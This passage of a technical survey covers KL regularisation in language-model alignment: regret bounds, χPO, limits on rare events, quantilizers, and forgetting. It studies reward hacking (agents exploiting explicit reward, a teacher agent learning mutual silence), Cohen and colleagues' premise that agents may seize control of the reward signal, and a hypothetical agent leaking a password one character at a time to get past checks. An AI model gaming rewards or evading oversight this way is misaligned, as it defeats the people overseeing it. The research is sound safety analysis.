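This measures the error under the policy the learner is about to sample from, so responses that add a lot to regret soon get more ratings. Squared uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds so far. Over a million rounds, the squared uncertainties add up to about 14, while their square roots add up to about 2,000.

In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the regret over T rounds changes as λ shrinks, for a single prompt with K responses. When λ is above √(K/T), the regret is at most about K · log²T/λ, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order K · log T/λ. When λ is smaller, the regret is about √(KT), as in a bandit problem with no penalty. Because of the logarithms, the first bound can exceed √(KT) even when λ is well above √(K/T). With K = 100, λ = 1 and a million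 rounds, K · log²T/λ is about 19,000, while √(KT) is 10,000. At a billion rounds, K · log²T/λ is about 43,000 and √(KT) is about 316,000.

In October 2026, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, extended these results to many classes of reward. Their learner aims to sample from an unknown tilted policy, not to find a single best response, so they too measure penalised regret. For the method with a bonus, the total is at most about

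min( √(qT), q/λ )

up to logarithmic factors. The complexity q is about K for K unrelated responses and d² for rewards that are linear in d features. The same rates hold for a method without a bonus that draws a reward function from a Bayesian posterior and tilts by it, provided that regret is averaged over the prior. The bounds also cover KL in the opposite direction, which penalises a learner for missing responses that the target often gives. The theory assumes bounded rewards, direct ratings and exact sampling, so it leaves out the computation needed to sample from a tilt. It also lacks a lower bound that matches in T, λ and complexity together.

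### Why greedy methods do well

Most alignment pipelines fit a reward and tilt the base model by it, without adding an exploration bonus. Theorists call this strategy greedy. Kang describes a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues that greedy learning also achieves logarithmic penalised regret. It can do so because the tilted policy still samples responses that the learner currently underrates, and so collects feedback on them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least exp(−1/λ) of its base probability. This minimum shrinks quickly as λ falls, and the regret bounds grow accordingly.

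| Method | Factor in the regret bound | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bonus | 1/λ | 1 | 10 |
| Greedy, from ratings | exp(1/λ)/λ | 2.7 | 220,000 |
| Greedy, from comparisons | exp(2/λ)/λ | 7.4 | 4.9 billion |

The second row comes from Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh and applies when the reward estimate stays within its confidence limits. The third is the factor Ji and colleagues list for Wu and colleagues' result. These are upper bounds, so greedy methods may do much better. But as λ approaches zero, a greedy learner can settle on a worse response after an unlucky start and never correct the mistake.

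In April 2026, Kang argued that greedy methods seem surprisingly effective because penalised regret is stricter than many applications need, since it requires the learner to reproduce every probability in π*_λ. Kang instead measures the gold reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks first. For greedy online learning, the total loss stays below a constant however many rounds there are. With a fixed dataset, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so about log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reduce it to ε.

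The proof assumes that under every candidate reward, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The learner then chooses the wrong response only if its estimation error is sizeable, which becomes exponentially unlikely as data accumulate. In simulations with six possible responses and λ between 1/3 and 1, the loss per round was close to zero well before round 100.

This margin is hard to justify for text, where moving a comma can produce a response of almost equal quality. Kang replies that people may not reliably notice such small differences, but the proof still holds only if there are none. The constant in the online bound can also be enormous. With pairwise comparisons, it grows like exp(8B/λ), where B is the largest absolute reward, and this factor is about 26 billion for B = 1 and λ = 1/3. Finally, always giving the top-ranked response means dropping the KL limit,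 which is safe only if the learned ranking is correct at the top, where proxy errors do the most damage.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Many developers have a single set of feedback on the base model's responses and can't collect more. Errors in the learned reward for responses that are rare in the data then persist, and a policy trained to increase that reward may favour those responses.

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting the uncertainty from each estimated reward. With high probability e is then never positive, so the average of e² under π_θ falls as θ rises. The regret is at most E_{π*_λ}[e(y)²]/(2λ), which averages the squared error under the optimal policy, so the data need to cover only the responses that π*_λ gives. This condition is called single-policy coverage.

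In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) used pessimism to reach a penalised regret of ε with about C/(λε) ratings, where C measures how poorly the base policy covers π*_λ. They also proved that a factor of this kind is unavoidable, although their upper and lower bounds define C slightly differently. In the lower bound, C is the largest density ratio of π*_λ to the base policy, which is 50 for a tilt that raises a success rate from 1% to 50%. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient.

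### Why a KL penalty alone can fail

DPO and standard reinforcement learning from human feedback use a KL penalty but don't subtract uncertainty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty is too weak to take the place of pessimism. They measure a policy's coverage by its average density ratio, C_π = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)], which equals one plus its chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

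E_π[|e(y)|] ≤ √( C_π · E_{π₀}[e(y)²] )

Chi-squared divergence therefore determines how well accuracy on base responses carries over to a new policy. KL divergence gives only the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which depends on the average of exp(e/λ) under the base policy. This average can be huge even when the mean-squared error is tiny.

The counterexample has four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a base probability of one half. Two rare responses each have a base probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth response has a reward of 0 and the remaining probability. About 14% of the time, the dataset contains neither rare response, so the learner can't tell which one is good. If it guesses wrong with n = 1,000 and λ = 0.05, the tilted policy gives the bad rare response 96% of the time. At λ =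 0.1, it still does so 13% of the time.

Preventing this collapse requires λ to be at least of order 1/log n. The full construction adds a second prompt, on which the safe response is only slightly better than the others. A λ that large stops the policy from favouring that response enough. So for any λ, there is a substantial chance that the KL-tilted policy does worse than always giving the safe response, by a gap of order 1/log n. Halving this gap requires squaring the number of comparisons.

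### Adding a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which maximises

E_π[r(y)] − λ · [ ½ · χ²(π‖π₀) + KL(π‖π₀) ]

Writing ρ(y) for the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y), the optimum satisfies

r(y) = λ · [ρ(y) + log ρ(y)] + constant

With the KL penalty alone, the bracket contains only log ρ(y), so χPO replaces log ρ with ρ + log ρ in the DPO loss and clips extreme differences.

The change matters most for rare responses. Under a KL penalty, the density ratio grows exponentially with reward, but after the change it can't exceed 1 + R/λ when rewards lie between 0 and R. In the counterexample with n = 1,000 and λ = 1/√n, the bad rare response appears at most 1.6% of the time, even if the learner guesses wrong.

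To see why this protects gold reward, apply the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to the Cauchy–Schwarz bound:

E_π[|e(y)|] ≤ (λ/2) · C_π + E_{π₀}[e(y)²]/(2λ)

The first term is the chi-squared penalty plus a constant, and the second doesn't depend on π. Maximising the penalised objective therefore maximises a lower bound on gold reward. For any policy with coverage C, about C/ε² comparisons are enough to come within ε of its gold reward, however poorly the data cover other policies. With the penalty, the loss in the counterexample shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

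Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives win rates after one and four passes through the data.

| λ | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Unlike χPO, DPO collapsed at the smaller λ. But their best results differ by less than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points, so the experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, not that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned. Equal values of λ also don't mean equal regularisation, because χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

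The protection makes it harder to promote good responses that are rare. For a right-or-wrong reward and a base policy that is correct 1% of the time, at λ = 0.2 the KL tilt is correct 60% of the time and the χPO optimum only 4.4%. Reaching 50% with χPO would require lowering λ to about 0.018.

The number of comparisons this guarantee requires contains a factor of e^(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 and 490 million for R = 5. The best λ also depends on the coverage of the policy that the developer hopes to match, which is usually unknown. Setting λ in proportion to 1/√n removes the need to know the coverage but raises the number of comparisons required from C/ε² to C²/ε².

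The 1/ε² rate applies to plain reward. Learning with a chi-squared penalty is faster when regret is measured on the penalised objective. Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove that about 1/(λε) ratings are enough for penalties of this type, without pessimism or a coverage condition. For a penalty of ½λ · χ², the regret is at most E_{π₀}[e(y)²]/(2λ), so errors matter only on the kind of responses found in the dataset. Coverage still limits what the policy can achieve, because the optimum it approaches stays close to well-covered responses unless λ is small.

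*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) drops the penalty and requires only one acceptable response. The learner sees several base responses to each training prompt, each labeled acceptable or not, and must later pick an acceptable one from k new draws. If the base policy produces an acceptable response with probability at least γ on every prompt, then k = log(1/ε)/γ draws contain one with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ = 1% and ε = 5%, that is 300 draws.

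Whether the learner can recognise the acceptable response depends on the set of candidate rewards. The set has an "alignment dimension" of at least d if there are d pairs of responses, each pair answering some prompt, such that for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some candidate reward accepts the chosen responses and rejects the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. Learning is therefore possible for any finite set of N candidates, since its dimension is at most log₂N.

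## What a small divergence promises about behaviour

A KL budget limits how probable any single event can become, but the limit is weak for rare events. This matters because developers who can't fully trust the reward may hope that staying close to the base model will rule out bad behaviour. They usually worry about something specific, such as the model leaking a password, whereas KL is an average over all responses.

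### The probability of a single event

Suppose the base policy produces some kind of response with probability p and the aligned policy produces it with probability a. The data processing inequality then gives the bound mentioned earlier:

a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π‖π₀)

The terms a · log a and (1 − a) · log(1 − a) add up to at least −log 2, and −(1 − a) · log(1 − p) is never negative. Therefore

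a ≤ (KL(π‖π₀) + log 2) / log(1/p)

At 10 nats, a one-in-a-million event can have a probability of at most 77%. Solving the first inequality exactly lowers this limit to 76%. The policy that reaches it makes the event more likely and keeps everything else in proportion.

The simpler formula is loose for small budgets because its log 2 term stays the same as the budget shrinks. For an event with a base probability of one in a million and a budget of 0.1 nats, it gives an upper limit of 5.7%. The exact limit is 1.2%, which is still 12,000 times the base probability. To keep the event's probability below one in a thousand, a developer would need a budget of about 0.006 nats.

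A limit on the density ratio is much stronger than a limit on the KL divergence. If no response can become more than M times as likely, then no event can either, so an event with probability p under the base model has probability a ≤ M · p under the new policy. Best-of-n has M = n, and best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base model.

| Base probability of the event | Limit at a KL of 10 nats | Limit for best-of-60,000 |
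|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 76% | 6% |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 0.006% |
| 1 in a trillion | 39% | 0.000006% |

Under a KL budget, making a one-in-a-million event a million times rarer in the base model only halves the limit, because the limit depends on log p. A Rényi budget of order 2 gives an intermediate limit, a ≤ √(p · exp(D₂)), which is 15% for a one-in-a-million event at 10 nats. A chi-squared budget gives the same bound, since exp(D₂) = 1 + χ².

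These are worst cases. The tilted policy makes an event more likely only if the event tends to come with higher reward, and leaves its probability unchanged if the event is independent of the reward.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule on the density-ratio limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by estimated utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their base proportions. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest disappear. (Where the cut-off falls within a group of ties, the rule keeps part of the group.)

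Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Since no density ratio exceeds 1/q,

E_π[c(y)] ≤ E_{π₀}[c(y)] / q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base policy, and the designer doesn't need to know what the cost is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. To see why, let the cost be 1 for any one action and 0 for all others. The guarantee then prevents that action from becoming more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. Under this cap, a strategy gains the most utility by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows until no probability is left.

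The quantilizer's KL from the base policy is log(1/q), so at 10 nats it draws from the top 1/22,026 of the base policy's responses. The table compares three policies at that divergence when rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. The event in the table is drawing a response from the highest-scoring millionth of the base policy's output, where an overrated response would do the most damage.

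| Policy at 10 nats | Largest density ratio | Average reward | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 22,000 | 4.1 | 2.2% |
| Best-of-60,000 | 60,000 | 4.3 | 5.8% |
| Tilted policy | no limit | 4.5 | 39% |

In this example, giving up 0.3 of reward makes the event 18 times less likely. This looks like a good trade whenever there is reason to doubt the top scores.

The cost guarantee has a weakness, because it counts harms without the benefits that may offset them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the explicit reward given to the agent and an implicit reward that the designer left out. Suppose the implicit reward never exceeds c and averages at least −k under human demonstrations. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least

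E_π[explicit reward] − k/q − (1 − q) · c/q

If c is zero, the explicit reward never underestimates performance, and only the k/q term remains. But if ordinary actions do hidden good as well as hidden harm, a quantilizer might favour actions that do the harm without the good. With q = 0.1, k = 0 and c = 1, true performance could fall 9 below the explicit reward. If the implicit reward has no upper limit, there is no guarantee, and only imitating the demonstrations is safe.

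Carey tested quantilizers on a hill-climbing car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, using 380 to 3,835 demonstrations per task. The quantilizers earned more true reward than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, because the fully optimised agents exploited the explicit reward. Compared with plain imitation, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and on pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

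### Longer responses and agent tasks

The limit on how much more likely an event can become depends on the total KL, though developers often quote KL per token. At 0.01 nats per token, a policy accumulates 13.8 nats in about 1,400 tokens, which is enough to make an event certain that had a one-in-a-million chance under the base model. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task would have to average no more than 0.0001 nats per token to stay within 10 nats.

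The average also doesn't show where the divergence occurs. A response with one token at 10 nats and 999 tokens at zero averages 0.01 nats per token. That single token may commit the agent to a different plan, which the base model then continues just as it would if it had generated the token itself.

Fixing the total budget causes the opposite difficulty. Suppose a long programming task needs 500 separate improvements, each requiring 0.1 nats of divergence. Together they require 50 nats, at which point the KL bound allows an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model to become certain. A budget of 10 nats would keep some protection but rule out most of the improvements.

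Long tasks also give the base policy more chances to go wrong. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the wrong database at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in 100,000 steps is 9.5%. A KL of 2.4 nats is then enough to make the deletion certain.

Density-ratio limits multiply across decisions. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to six decisions can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as under the base policy, and MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, assuming that harms are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy. Under this assumption, total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision. A q-quantilizer increases each of these at most 1/q-fold, so the ratios don't multiply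 and the total also grows at most 1/q-fold. The assumption fails when actions are harmful only in combination, as when an agent leaks a password one character at a time in messages that are individually harmless.

Selecting among complete runs avoids multiplying the bound at every step. Best-of-100 on whole tasks makes any sequence of events at most 100 times as likely, however many steps the task has. But the developer has to run each task 100 times in an environment where the rejected runs can do no damage.

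### When the base model only imitates people

All these limits are relative to the base policy's probabilities. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is a problem when the base policy is a prediction of what trusted people would do. Training makes KL(people‖model) small and the penalty makes KL(agent‖model) small, but KL(agent‖people) can still be infinite. Suppose the people never take some action, but the model's uncertainty gives it a 1% probability. If the model otherwise matches the people, KL(people‖model) is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model has zero KL from it, but takes that action 1% of the time.

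Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This form of Bayesian prediction considers every computable predictor and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose an event that has never happened and a level of utility below the maximum. For every predictor, there is another that agrees with it until the event, then expects people to switch to a policy that exceeds the chosen level.
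2. The second program is longer by some number of bits D, enough to describe the event, the utility function and the target level. Its prior weight is at least 2^(−D) times the first one's.
3. The two predictors agree on everything before the event, so no earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. After the event, the imitator must therefore give the high-utility policy some credence. An agent can adopt that policy for the rest of its existence at a total KL below D/log 2.

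The theorem holds however carefully the people behind the data behave. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it or that it does harm. To argue for those conclusions, Cohen and colleagues add the premises that the reward is imperfect, that near-maximal reward requires something like seizing control of the reward signal, and that the agent is clever enough to discover this. The bound is within 10 nats only if D is under 7 bits, which is far too few to describe a realistic reward and event. With D = 100 bits the bound is 144 nats, which a budget of 0.01 nats per token would reach after 14,400 tokens. The theorem is therefore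 a much stronger objection to per-token budgets in long-running agents than to a tight total budget.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without chat training. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive a sentiment classifier found the student's replies. Mixtral was also the base policy. The team built the policy network so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a set budget, and analysed three runs at 20 nats and three at 10. (They discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because it had learned too little.)

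At 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, after which the base model also gave continued silence a high probability. The 10-nat agent did the same with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and chose the base model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. When the team lengthened the conversations without raising the total KL budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the KL per token had fallen.

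Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, and infer that the agent is further from people than from the model. This is plausible but rests on a guess about the training data. Language models also tend to continue any repeated pattern, which could explain why continued silence adds so little KL divergence, without the theory. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

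They propose changing the base policy and keeping the KL constraint, which they don't think is at fault. Under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximising actions would gain probability, even if the base policy were a perfect model of people. A finite KL from a perfect model, by contrast, rules out any action that people would never take. Their proposed base policy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible predictor gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true predictor is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probabilities never exceed the true ones, so a policy within a given KL of the imitator is also within that KL of the people it imitates. For example, if three plausible predictors give an action 2%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and an agent with a finite KL budget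 can never take it.

Nobody can yet compute this imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of models as a substitute where catastrophes are possible. The imitator might also ask for help often at first, though the probability of asking goes to zero over time. An agent this close to human behaviour would also lose some of the benefit of superhuman ability.

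### Does KL predict lost abilities?

Developers also use KL to protect skills the base model already has. If they measure the divergence on prompts that test a skill, then by Pinsker's inequality, accuracy on those prompts can't fall by more than √(KL/2). *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound of this kind, with KL written as response length times the average KL per token. For 500-token answers at 0.001 nats per token, KL is 0.5, so accuracy could fall by as much as 50 percentage points.

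A model has too many skills to test individually. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked whether KL divergence from the base model on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting on other tasks. No theorem guarantees that it does, since a policy could match the base model on those prompts and differ everywhere else.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. For each task they compared dozens of settings of supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all of their old abilities, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost more. The difference was clearest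 in mathematics.

To test explanations of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train to convergence. They first trained it to classify clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. A quadratic curve in KL(π₀‖π) explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. KL(π‖π₀), the direction usually penalised, explained 93%, total variation 80%, and measures of how far the weights moved between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL(π₀‖π) explained 71%.

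The best evidence that KL itself affects forgetting comes from an intervention. For the digit task, *RL's Razor* calculates the perfectly accurate labelling with the smallest KL from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning seems to come from learning from the model's own outputs. On the chemistry task, a version that learned only from correct samples did about as well as GRPO, while a method that used fixed examples of both right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* also proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct policy nearest the base. Dymetman's tiny models collapsed onto a few sequences, which suggests that real training may not meet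 those conditions.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the difference between the methods but found a looser link between KL and forgetting. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning gained 25 points and lost 36 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 60 and lost nothing. Across their experiments, the correlation between KL(π₀‖π) and forgetting was only 0.52. One run lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, and another lost nothing at 70.6. These two runs used different models and tasks, so a tighter relation could hold within each task. But when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, one supervised run lost 29 points at a KL of 48, while another lost 35 at a KL of only 39.

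Chen and colleagues also found that supervised training could avoid most forgetting if the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. In their simulations, the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the shape of the policy. A policy with a single peak forgot slightly more under the reinforcement learning objective, but one with separate peaks for old and new tasks kept the old peak almost unchanged unless the new target was far away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) similarly proves that when the peaks are well separated, the pressure on a correct old peak is exponentially small.

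Other work shows that the examples and the model also matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on answers from a large Qwen model damaged a Gemma model much more broadly than it damaged a smaller Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model outperformed the models trained by reinforcement learning when tested on a hard science benchmark outside the training domain. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of the base model's internal circuits, and suggests that this may explain forgetting that KL alone doesn't predict.

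*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the link between KL and forgetting. In its experiments, which taught models new facts from documents, the correlation between the two ranged from +0.54 to −0.55 depending on the model, the documents and the skill. But each correlation came from only six training methods, and with six points even a correlation of 0.8 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the link outside reinforcement learning tasks.

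In their experiments, an explicit KL penalty preserved the mathematics score of a smaller model much better than that of a larger one. Fine-tuning on a set of news articles cut the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37 to 24 without the penalty, but only to 36 with it. The 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 50 to 24 without the penalty and to 28 with it. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. However, the small Qwen3 model described earlier lost mathematical ability without a KL term. A developer who wants to protect a particular skill therefore has to test it, regardless of the KL.
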